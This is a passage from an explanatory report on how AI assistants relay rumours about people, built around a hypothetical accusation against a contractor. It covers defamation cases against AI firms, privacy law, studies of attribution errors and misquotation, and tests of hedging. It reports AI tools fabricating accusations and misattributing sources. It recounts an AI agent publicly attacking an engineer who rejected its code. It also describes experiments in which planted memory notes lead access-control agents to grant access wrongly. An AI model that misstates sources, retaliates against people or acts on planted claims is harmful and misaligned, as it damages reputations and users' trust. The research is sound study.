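Cautious wording helps only to a degree. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. The firm has to prove only the meaning its answer conveyed. But it can't prove reasonable suspicion by showing that three colleagues repeated the rumour. It would need evidence of something Marek did, such as an invoice for a day when he wasn't on site.

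Telling one person can be enough for a defamation claim, although a claimant in England must also show serious harm to their reputation. Courts in some US states, including Georgia, don't count a message between employees of the same company as published if the recipient had a work reason to receive it. In those states, Marek's case might fail at the start.

### Exceptions to the rule

The fair report privilege protects accurate accounts of official proceedings and documents. If a court had found that Marek defrauded a client, the assistant could tell Jo so, even if the court was wrong. The privilege doesn't cover the rumour, because Priya's message isn't an official document. It also wouldn't protect the assistant if a client had only accused Marek of fraud in court and the assistant told Jo that he had committed it.

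The neutral reportage defence protects journalists who report a newsworthy accusation without endorsing it. A US appeals court recognised it in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), for serious charges that a prominent, responsible organisation makes against a public figure. Many other US courts have rejected or not adopted it. English law has a related defence for impartial accounts of a dispute on a matter of public interest. Neither defence fits the answer to Jo, because Priya isn't a prominent organisation, Marek isn't a public figure, and they have no public dispute.

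Qualified privilege is a much more promising defence. It protects a statement when the speaker and listener share a legitimate interest in its subject, or when the speaker has a duty to make it and the listener has an interest in hearing it. A manager about to hire a contractor, for example, has an interest in knowing whether the contractor overcharges. The speaker loses the privilege by abusing it, such as by spreading the claim more widely than necessary or making it out of spite.

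Under section 602 of the *Restatement*, a speaker on a privileged occasion may pass on a rumour, even one they believe to be false, if they present it as a rumour and passing it on is reasonable. Whether it is reasonable depends on the relationship between the parties, the importance of the interests at stake and the harm likely to follow. The answer proposed for Jo's hiring decision has a good chance of meeting this test. "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices" would fail it because it presents the rumour as fact.

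If Jo is merely curious, the firm has a much weaker claim to the privilege because she has no decision to make. Truth is usually a complete defence to defamation, but repeating the rumour about Marek's medication may still break privacy or data-protection law even if the rumour is true.

It is uncertain how courts will apply the privilege to software, because spite and belief are states of mind, and a court would have to decide whose state of mind counts when a model writes the answer.

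### The AI cases so far

Most of the best-known AI defamation lawsuits concern claims that a system allegedly made up or attached to the wrong party. Four of the five cases below involve Google, which shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews with its search results.

| Case | Claim at issue | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. | OpenAI won on 19 May 2025. |
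| Two publishers against Google, Munich (26 O 869/26) | AI Overviews linked the publishers to subscription scams. | The court granted most of a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026. Google said it would appeal. |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. | The court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. |
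| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | The author James Keene alleges that AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murder. | Part of the case is going ahead. Keene amended his complaint on 14 October 2026. |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The solar company alleges that an AI Overview reported a state lawsuit that didn't exist. | A federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026. |

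In *Battle v. Microsoft*, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, a technologist named Jeffery Battle sued after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to arbitration, so it hasn't decided who was right. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it confused two contractors called Marek and attached a claim about one to the other.

#### Links and warnings

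The Munich case began with a search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The regional court, LG München I (2026), describes an overview that began with "Yes", listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. The overview linked the publishers to unconnected companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publishers.

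Google argued that users could see from the links that the overview rested on other people's websites, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court said that a speaker remains liable even if further research could prove the statement wrong. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview was a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

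The Georgia court gave warnings much more weight. According to Haynes Boone, it held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the answer itself contained warnings and contradictions. The journalist didn't believe it at first and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Jo is in a different position because she can't check the rumour as quickly and may assume that the assistant already has.

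Google again relied on its warnings in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), but Judge Adams declined to rule on them without evidence of what users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require the recipient to have believed the claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the judge in *Keene* likewise treated whether a disclaimer appeared as a disputed fact.

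A general notice that AI makes mistakes may therefore not protect the firm. Telling Jo that none of the three colleagues claims to have seen the invoices is better protection, because this warning concerns the particular accusation and she will read it with the answer. It would also help show that the firm presented the story as a rumour.

#### Fault and notice

The rulings also differ because the claimants had to prove different things. The Munich publishers asked for an order to stop the statements, and under German law they didn't have to show Google was at fault. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person such as Marek usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

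Walters couldn't prove negligence or malice. Haynes Boone reports that he offered no evidence of negligence, that the court treated him as a public figure for this purpose, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors counted against a finding of malice. He also admitted that he had suffered no harm. The judgment comes from one trial court and rests on unusual facts. When Adams discussed it fourteen months later, she cited no appeal.

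Wolf River appears to have a stronger case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company doesn't seem to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Wolf River alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the false claim, even though Wolf River's chief executive denied it. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The court didn't consider any of this in its January ruling, which held only that Google had missed the deadline for moving the case to federal court.

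Notifying a publisher that a statement is false can give a claimant evidence of fault that he would otherwise lack. Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he dates between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google argued that he hadn't shown what the letters said. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, and that this was enough at this stage.

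Delaware lets a case proceed if the claimant could possibly win. The judge even accepted, for now, that Google's AI had made false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a figure that allegedly came from the AI itself. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on output from a system he called unreliable. The ruling doesn't show that the figure is right or that Starbuck will win.

Keene's complaint also depends heavily on notice. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say this. He says he complained three times and that Google privately apologised. According to Bot Mutiny, he also alleges that an overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026 and that another called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin" in September. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he must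 prove actual malice. Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October 2026.

In Munich, the publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address, so they used its online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar overview. The court did not decide whether Google had to check its overviews before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources. It also held that changing the text later didn't remove the risk that the claims would return.

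If Marek tells the firm that the rumour is false, continuing to relay it becomes much harder to defend. To correct the claim, the firm needs a way to receive his complaint and find every stored copy.

#### What the cases imply for a faithful relay

An assistant that accurately reports Priya's message has not made the central mistake in these cases. The Munich court stressed that Google's overview made claims that appeared in none of its sources. But the court also relied on the fact that the overview organised and evaluated information in its own words, which an assistant does even when it gets every fact right.

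Part of the judgment deals with something close to relaying other people's claims. Google pointed to reviews in which customers complained about, for example, paying for subscriptions they never received. LG München I held that reviews by unknown users didn't prove the complaints true. Google had the burden of proof because the claims were so damaging, and it hadn't shown that a person or its AI had checked them. The court also found that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. This suggests that an assistant can't safely turn anonymous complaints into statements of fact, even if people really made those complaints.

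The injunction against Google also covers a hedged claim in the overview, that there were "indications" of scams at one of the publishers. The court treated this wording as part of an opinion, but an unlawful one because it rested on false facts.

Other German rulings show that AI summaries don't always create liability. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of 1 June 2026 about overviews that named cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. The overviews largely stayed within their linked sources, and the court held that Google had not used the brands as its own advertising. That was a trademark case, so it gives only limited support to an assistant that relays an accusation. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected surgeons' complaint about an overview because the overview wasn't false when read in full. The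 court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview.

The Munich injunction is also provisional. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal. No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

#### Immunity for other people's content

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes a large exception to the repetition rule. Courts may not treat an online service or its user as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied this protection to a woman who had posted another person's article online.

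In its *Starbuck* motion, Google challenged publication, malice and damages, but assumed for that motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. The opinion records no argument about Section 230, and Haynes Boone doesn't list one among OpenAI's arguments in *Walters*. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the speakers think Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

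A case in which an assistant accurately passed on someone's message would be a better test of Section 230 immunity than these cases. If the assistant shows Priya's exact words to Jo, the firm can argue that Section 230 protects it because the information came from Priya. That argument is weaker if the assistant rewrites the message, and weakest if it adds an accusation Priya didn't make.

European law offers less protection. Google also relied on the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects services that host other people's content, but the Munich court held that the overview was Google's own content.

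### Accuracy and correction under the GDPR

The Munich court did not apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because the GDPR protects people and the claimants were companies. Marek is a person, so if the firm is in the EU, he has rights over what it records about him, whether or not the record has damaged his reputation. The United Kingdom has very similar rules.

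Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under the UK regulator's guidance, a record of an opinion can be accurate even if the person it is about disagrees with it, provided the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. By the same reasoning, an assistant's record of a false rumour can be accurate if it reads "Priya wrote that Sam had heard a client dropped Marek for padding invoices", but not if it reads only "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices".

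An accurate record of a rumour may still be unlawful. The firm needs a legal basis for keeping it, may not keep it longer than its purpose requires, and faces stricter rules for health information. The firm would find it very difficult to justify keeping a remark about Marek's medication.

The GDPR also gives Marek a way to find out about the rumour. If the firm collects data about him from somebody else, it must normally tell him within a month. He can ask for a copy of the data and any available information about its source. The firm may have to withhold Priya's or Sam's name to protect them.

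If the record is wrong, Marek can have it corrected, or completed with a statement of his own. He can also require the firm to restrict its use of the record while it checks a disputed fact. After a correction, the firm must inform everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The firm therefore needs a log of who received the story.

Chatbots make these duties harder to meet because a false claim may come from the model rather than from an entry that someone can edit. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. According to noyb, ChatGPT had said he was convicted of murdering two of his sons, mixing the invented crime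 with true details such as his home town. Both were complaints to regulators, so they don't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. The taskforce said in its May 2024 report that warning users about possible errors helps them avoid misunderstandings but isn't enough by itself to satisfy the accuracy rule. In Marek's case, the firm can at least correct or delete the stored entry, which is much easier than changing what a model learned in training.

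### Consumer reports about job applicants

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates many background checks. The Act covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life that employers use to decide whom to hire. It applies to reports from a "consumer reporting agency", an organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others, usually for a fee.

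An assistant that searches a firm's own messages on behalf of one of its managers would normally fall outside this definition, but a company that uses AI to collect information about applicants and sells the profiles to employers may fall inside it. In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in California, alleging that its assessments of candidates were consumer reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau read the Act broadly in its 2024 guidance on AI hiring tools and withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the Act still applies.

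If it does apply, the agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy. The employer must tell the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, and must get the applicant's permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can dispute an error, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. Courts disagree about whether the employment rules protect independent contractors, so Marek might not benefit from them.

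The Act has a stricter rule for damaging information that an agency gets by interviewing a person's friends, neighbours or associates. The agency may not report it unless the person interviewed was the best possible source, or the agency has followed reasonable procedures to confirm it with another source who has independent and direct knowledge. If an agency had interviewed Priya about Marek, it couldn't confirm what she said with Anna or Sam, because neither has direct knowledge.

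## Wording the claim: attribution and hedging

After the firm decides that Jo may hear the story about Marek, the assistant still has to choose how to word it. Jo will judge Marek by that wording, and so would a court.

### Three kinds of certainty

A sentence that relays a claim can express three things:

- how sure the source was
- how sure the assistant is that the claim is true
- how sure the assistant is that it is reporting the source correctly

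In Marek's case these differ widely. Priya didn't say whether she believed the story. The assistant has good reason to doubt it, because the earlier figures put the chance that Marek padded his invoices at 14% at most. But if the assistant has just reopened Priya's message, it can be almost certain of what she wrote.

The source's certainty, the assistant's certainty that it is reporting her correctly, and the credibility of the accusation can each change separately. If Priya wrote again to say she was convinced, the assistant would still have learnt nothing new about the invoices. If only a one-line memory entry of her message remained, the assistant would have to be less sure that it was reporting her correctly. If the client's accountant confirmed the padding, the accusation would become much more credible, although Priya would still have passed on only a rumour.

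If the assistant writes "Marek reportedly padded invoices", Jo can't tell whether Priya was unsure, the assistant doubts the story, or the assistant doesn't know exactly who said what. She might not even take "reportedly" as a warning, since journalists also use it for things they believe but didn't see. An agent deciding whether to pay Marek's next invoice would have the same problem.

The assistant can avoid this by wording each kind of certainty differently. "Priya wrote that Sam had heard this" needs no hedge, because the assistant can check it against her message. "She didn't say whether she believed it" describes the source. "I think this is weak evidence" makes clear that the view is the assistant's own.

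The assistant shouldn't tell Jo that the chance is 14%, because that number comes from illustrative figures and she would probably assume that somebody had measured it. A firm that tracked how its past rumours turned out could give her a measured rate.

### Five answers to Jo

The table gives five ways to tell Jo the same story.

| Version | Answer to Jo | What Jo can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices." | Somebody has established this. She has nobody to ask and no obvious reason to check. |
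| Vague hedge | "A client reportedly dropped Marek for padding invoices." | Somebody said so. It could have been the client, a newspaper or half the office. |
| Source only | "Priya says that a client dropped Marek for padding invoices." | Priya knows this, perhaps from the client. Jo can ask her. |
| Source and chain | "Priya said Sam had heard that a client dropped Marek for padding invoices." | The story is second-hand at best. Jo can question Priya or Sam, but she can't tell whether the assistant has checked it. |
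| Full statement | "Priya wrote on 12 October that Sam had heard a client dropped Marek for padding invoices. She didn't name the client or Sam's source. Two other colleagues told me the same story, but both got it from Sam. I haven't seen the invoices or heard from the client or Marek. The client could tell you why the contract ended, and the invoices and timesheets would show whether he overcharged." | There is one rumour, and the assistant has nothing that confirms it. She knows whom to ask and what evidence to ask for. |

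Naming only Priya may mislead Jo more than "reportedly" would, even though it looks more careful, because it makes Priya sound like a witness. "Says" also suggests that Priya still stands by the story, when the assistant has only one message from October.

Naming Sam as Priya's source corrects the impression that Priya is a witness. But if Jo later hears the story from Anna, Jo may take that as confirmation. The full statement prevents this by making clear that the other colleagues also heard it from Sam.

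The full statement is nearly 70 words long, and Jo may want something shorter. The assistant could tell her: "Priya passed on a rumour from Sam that a client dropped Marek for padding invoices. Nobody I've heard from claims to have seen the invoices." This leaves out the date and the other colleagues but keeps the source, how the rumour was passed on, and the lack of evidence. It also puts "rumour" before the accusation, so Jo learns that the claim is a rumour even if she stops reading early.

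### How assistants attribute what they read

Tests on real documents show that assistants sometimes produce the flat version. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave a task like one a reporter might have to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google product that cites passages from the user's own documents. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers, and asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

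Twelve of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they made baseless remarks about a document's intended audience, or presented somebody's opinion as fact, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Some answers hedged with phrases such as "is seen as", but didn't say whose view it was.

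NotebookLM made errors in 13% of its answers, and each of the other two tools made errors in 40%. Hagar and colleagues attribute the difference to NotebookLM's citations, but the tools differ in other ways, and with so few answers the gap could be due to chance. They don't report how many of the errors were attribution drift. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 tools made this mistake, but not of how often they made it.

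The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

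They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31%. This category includes answers with no sources, cited pages that didn't contain the claim, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from.

Gemini accounts for much of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different organisation or to nothing. The EBU suspects that the request to use the broadcaster's material may have caused this. If so, the problem would be less common in ordinary use.

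Only 6% of answers had a significant problem with stating opinions as facts, which is closer to what could happen to Priya's message. For instance, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", when its source was an interview with a politician.

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in that earlier test to 37% in the later one, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The ratings depend partly on who made them. The journalists judged how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters.

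According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. They don't appear to have published another round by early December 2026.

Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a different kind of test, in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and avoided repeating them uncritically more often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. The results for chatbots are encouraging, but an assistant can look up what others have written about well-known propaganda, whereas nobody has published a correction of the rumour about Marek.

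### Rules for the wording

The assistant should name the source if it is allowed to, and say whether the source made the claim or only repeated it. In the EBU study, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics said. The assistant would make the same mistake if it wrote "Priya accuses Marek of padding invoices" when Priya was repeating someone else. If it may not name Priya, Jo learns much more from "a colleague who was repeating someone else" than from "sources".

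A description can also mislead by leaving out a relevant connection. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors found in the study, describes an answer in which Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that this person was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

Misreporting a source can harm the source too. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Jo might likewise blame Priya for an accusation that the assistant had strengthened.

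A hedge should go on the part of the claim that is in doubt. "Priya may have said that a client dropped Marek" hedges the wrong part, because the assistant can read Priya's message and see what she said. Jo can't tell from "A client may have dropped Marek for padding invoices" whether the doubt concerns the lost contract or the reason for it. If the firm had proof that the contract ended, the assistant could write, "The contract ended in September. Sam heard it was because of padded invoices, but I have nothing that confirms the reason."

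An assistant can also hedge the right part of a claim but misstate why it is uncertain. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity gave a death toll of 10,000 to 100,000 and added that the figures had not been officially confirmed. The range came from a forecast made just after the earthquake, but the caveat made it sound like a count awaiting confirmation. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE said the best wording would have named the forecasting model and given its 35% probability for that range.

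The verb the assistant uses to report a claim also affects how Jo understands it. "Said" is neutral, while "claimed" suggests disbelief, and "revealed" or "confirmed" implies that the accusation is true. If Priya had written "I bet Marek pads his invoices", the assistant should report that she was guessing, because "Priya said that Marek pads his invoices" would present her guess as a firm statement.

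The assistant also needs to say what it has and hasn't checked. "I haven't checked this" is different from "I searched the firm's messages and found nothing that confirms it", and neither means "There is no evidence". An assistant that can't see the client's files has no basis for making the last statement. When somebody asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing about the matter on a Georgian broadcaster's website and wrongly concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

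A plural can make one source look like several, as when an AI writes "Colleagues have raised concerns about Marek's invoices" after only one colleague has. "There are concerns about Marek" is no better, because it doesn't show how many people raised them. In one answer on climate change, Gemini attributed its statements to "many experts" but named only a few organisations.

All of this has to be in the sentence itself. A link to Priya's message would let Jo check the answer, but she may never open it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

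### Quotation marks

Quotation marks mean that the words inside them are exactly the source's. On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had publicly attacked after he rejected code it had written. The article included what looked like quotations from his blog, but Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he hadn't written them.

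Ars Technica withdrew the article two days later. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), the site's editor apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The reporter said he had been ill with a fever and had wanted an AI tool to extract exact passages from the blog post. When the tool refused, he said, he pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and mistook the paraphrase it produced for Shambaugh's own words. He didn't compare it with the post. Ars Technica later fired him.

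According to the reporter, the quotation marks turned a paraphrase that might otherwise have done no harm into a false statement about what a real person had written.

AI assistants also introduce errors into quotations themselves. In the EBU study, 1,053 answers contained direct quotations, and 12% of those had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right speaker.

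Misquotation is one of the easier errors to prevent. Before the assistant sends an answer, a program can search for each quotation in the stored message and remove the quotation marks if it finds no exact match. It should also check that the message came from the person named.

An exact match can still mislead. Suppose Priya typed, "Sam heard a client dropped Marek for padding invoices." If the assistant told Jo that Priya wrote "a client dropped Marek for padding invoices", the program would pass the quotation because every word is in her message. The assistant should quote the whole sentence, or at least include the words that show where the claim came from.

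### Whether a model's uncertainty words mean anything

Hedges would be more useful if a model always meant the same thing by them. Jo could then learn what the assistant means by "probably", even if she uses the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

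To measure how confident a model was in each sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 2 out of 10 did, the confidence was 80%. They then averaged the model's confidence over all its sentences that contained a particular hedge, such as "probably".

These averages predicted confidence fairly well for new questions from the same set, but less well for questions from different sets. For GPT-5, the confidence behind a sentence differed from the average for its hedge by 11 percentage points within a set and 26 points across sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with differences of 8 and 12 points. So "probably" may express different levels of confidence in answers about different subjects.

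Different hedges also stood for much the same level of confidence. Most models ranked them in a similar order from one set to the next, partly because Liu and Cohan had included sentences with no hedge in the ranking. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings (where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. This suggests that Jo can learn something from whether a model hedges, but often little from which hedge it chooses.

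Developers can train models to match their words to their confidence more closely, but that wouldn't solve the problem with Marek. The confidence measure shows how consistently a model gives the same answer, so an assistant could score 100% by repeating Priya's accusation every time. Developers should therefore base the wording on the record of who said what and how they knew, rather than let the model choose the hedge.

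### How readers take hedges

People disagree about what hedges mean. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the wording.

Hedging in the first person also seems to affect people more than hedging impersonally. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

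That favours "I haven't seen the invoices" over "This is unconfirmed", though the experiment was about medical facts, not accusations. Even with first-person hedges, people still accepted some of the wrong answers.

### Objections to hedging

Some object that an assistant that hedges everything is useless, and they are right about blanket warnings. Suppose the assistant adds "this may be inaccurate" to 90% of its false statements and 90% of its true ones. Seeing the warning then doesn't change the odds that a statement is false. If the assistant adds it to 90% of the false statements but only 10% of the true ones, seeing the warning multiplies those odds by nine.

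The assistant should therefore state a meeting time from Jo's calendar without hedging, and save its warnings for claims like the one about Marek. The EBU toolkit says assistants should convey the appropriate level of uncertainty rather than as much as possible. The journalists in the EBU study found too little doubt more often than too much. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of questions, and one BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when it should have written "we don't know".

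A specific warning also helps Jo check the claim. If the AI says "nobody I've heard from claims to have seen the invoices" instead of "this may be inaccurate", she knows what evidence to look for.

The other objection, that even a carefully worded accusation can leave Jo suspicious of Marek, is harder to answer. In experiments published in 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about political candidates. Asking in a headline whether a candidate had links to the Mafia damaged people's impression of him almost as much as stating that he did. Denying the link also did some damage.

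Headlines are much shorter than the full statement to Jo, and none of these experiments tested whether details about the source and the missing evidence reduce the suspicion. Such details may help, but relying on them to protect Marek would be unwise.

It also wouldn't help Marek if the assistant volunteered that there was no evidence he had padded his invoices. If Jo hadn't heard the rumour, she would learn of it this way. She would learn of it from the full statement too, but she could then ask the client why the contract ended. If the client told her that it had run out, she would have a reason to stop suspecting Marek.

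## Acting on a relayed claim and correcting a false one

Before she decides anything, Jo can ask the client why Marek's contract ended. An AI agent that screens contractors might reject him because of the rumour without asking anyone. Agents that grant access to files, approve spending or send reports to outside bodies may also act on what one person said about another.

A decision usually can't include a hedge the way an answer can. The agent can tell Jo that the evidence against Marek is weak, but it can't partly reject his application. Anyone who later opens his file will see only "rejected" and may assume that somebody checked the claim.

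### How much evidence an action needs

The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence an agent needs before it acts. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, *B* the loss that acting prevents if it is true, and *H* the harm that acting does if it is false. On average, acting does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*).

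This example keeps the earlier assumption that padded invoices would cost the firm £10,000. The other amounts below are invented. Asking for past invoices costs £200 in staff time whether or not Marek is honest.

| Action | Harm if the claim is false | Loss prevented if it is true | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Marek for past invoices | £200 | £9,800 | 2% |
| Reject him | £30,000 | £10,000 | 75% |
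| Report him to the police | £90,000 | £10,000 | 90% |

The rumour has at most a 14% chance of being true, so the agent should ask for the invoices but should not reject Marek or report him.

The answer depends on whose losses count. Most of the £30,000 is income Marek would lose. If the agent counted only the £500 the firm might spend on finding someone else, the chance needed to reject him would fall to about 5%, and the rumour would be enough to rule him out. A firm that wants its agent to treat contractors fairly has to tell it to count their losses, or forbid it to reject anyone over an unchecked claim.

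### How agents act on what they remember

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested whether agents weigh remembered claims at all. He had models act as an access-control agent, which compares a person's clearance with the clearance a file requires, then grants the request, denies it, or escalates it if it can't tell whether the person qualifies. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, were viewer, editor, admin and owner. The requests came from Alice, a fictional colleague who was only a viewer.

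For the central case, Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice had become an admin, and unrelated messages followed. The promotion had been real and nobody tried to deceive the agent, but Alice had since lost the role. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the conversations into stored facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used those facts to decide 16 requests per product.

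When the conversation also mentioned that Alice had lost the role, both products recorded the change and the agent granted no requests it shouldn't have. When the news never reached the memory, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact in all four conversations, and the agent then wrongly granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

These percentages depend on which files Alice asked for. In a related test that covered every access level, models that were falsely told Alice was an admin gave her access to everything an admin may open and refused only what required an owner.

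Kwon describes the stored remarks as hedged, but in a version with an attacker, he planted notes such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", which is casual but expresses no doubt. His test of Zep, a third memory product, is better evidence that software removes real hedges. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat statement for 11 of 12 people and dropped the source of an attributed claim for all 12, though it never removed "probably".

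#### Confident wording counts for more than the source

Kwon then put the false claim directly into the agent's prompt, using different wordings. The table shows the share of requests that three models wrongly granted, out of 20 for each wording.

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| "Reportedly" | 85% | 85% | 60% |
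| "Someone said" | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "I heard" | 0% | 25% | 85% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| "Unverified" | 0% | 0% | 15% |

In a larger test with five models, four treated "reportedly" exactly like a plain statement. The models' explanations suggest two different reasons. When GPT-4o mini and Llama granted a request, their explanations never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet's mentioned it in 18 of 19 grants. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, so newer models may have less of this problem.

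Naming a source made little difference. The five models wrongly granted 81% of requests when the claim had no source. Adding "a user states" lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but hardly changed it for the others. Falsely stating that the claim came from the "system of record" left the rate at 81% for all five. Kwon found the same pattern when agents approved spending based on an inflated budget figure. So Jo can learn whom to question from "Priya says", but an agent may ignore the attribution.

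A false claim can also take something away from a person, which is closer to what could happen to Marek. When Alice was an admin but the prompt described her as a viewer, three models denied every legitimate request. When the prompt introduced the claim with "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated the requests, while GPT-4o mini still denied them all.

#### Warnings compared with a second source

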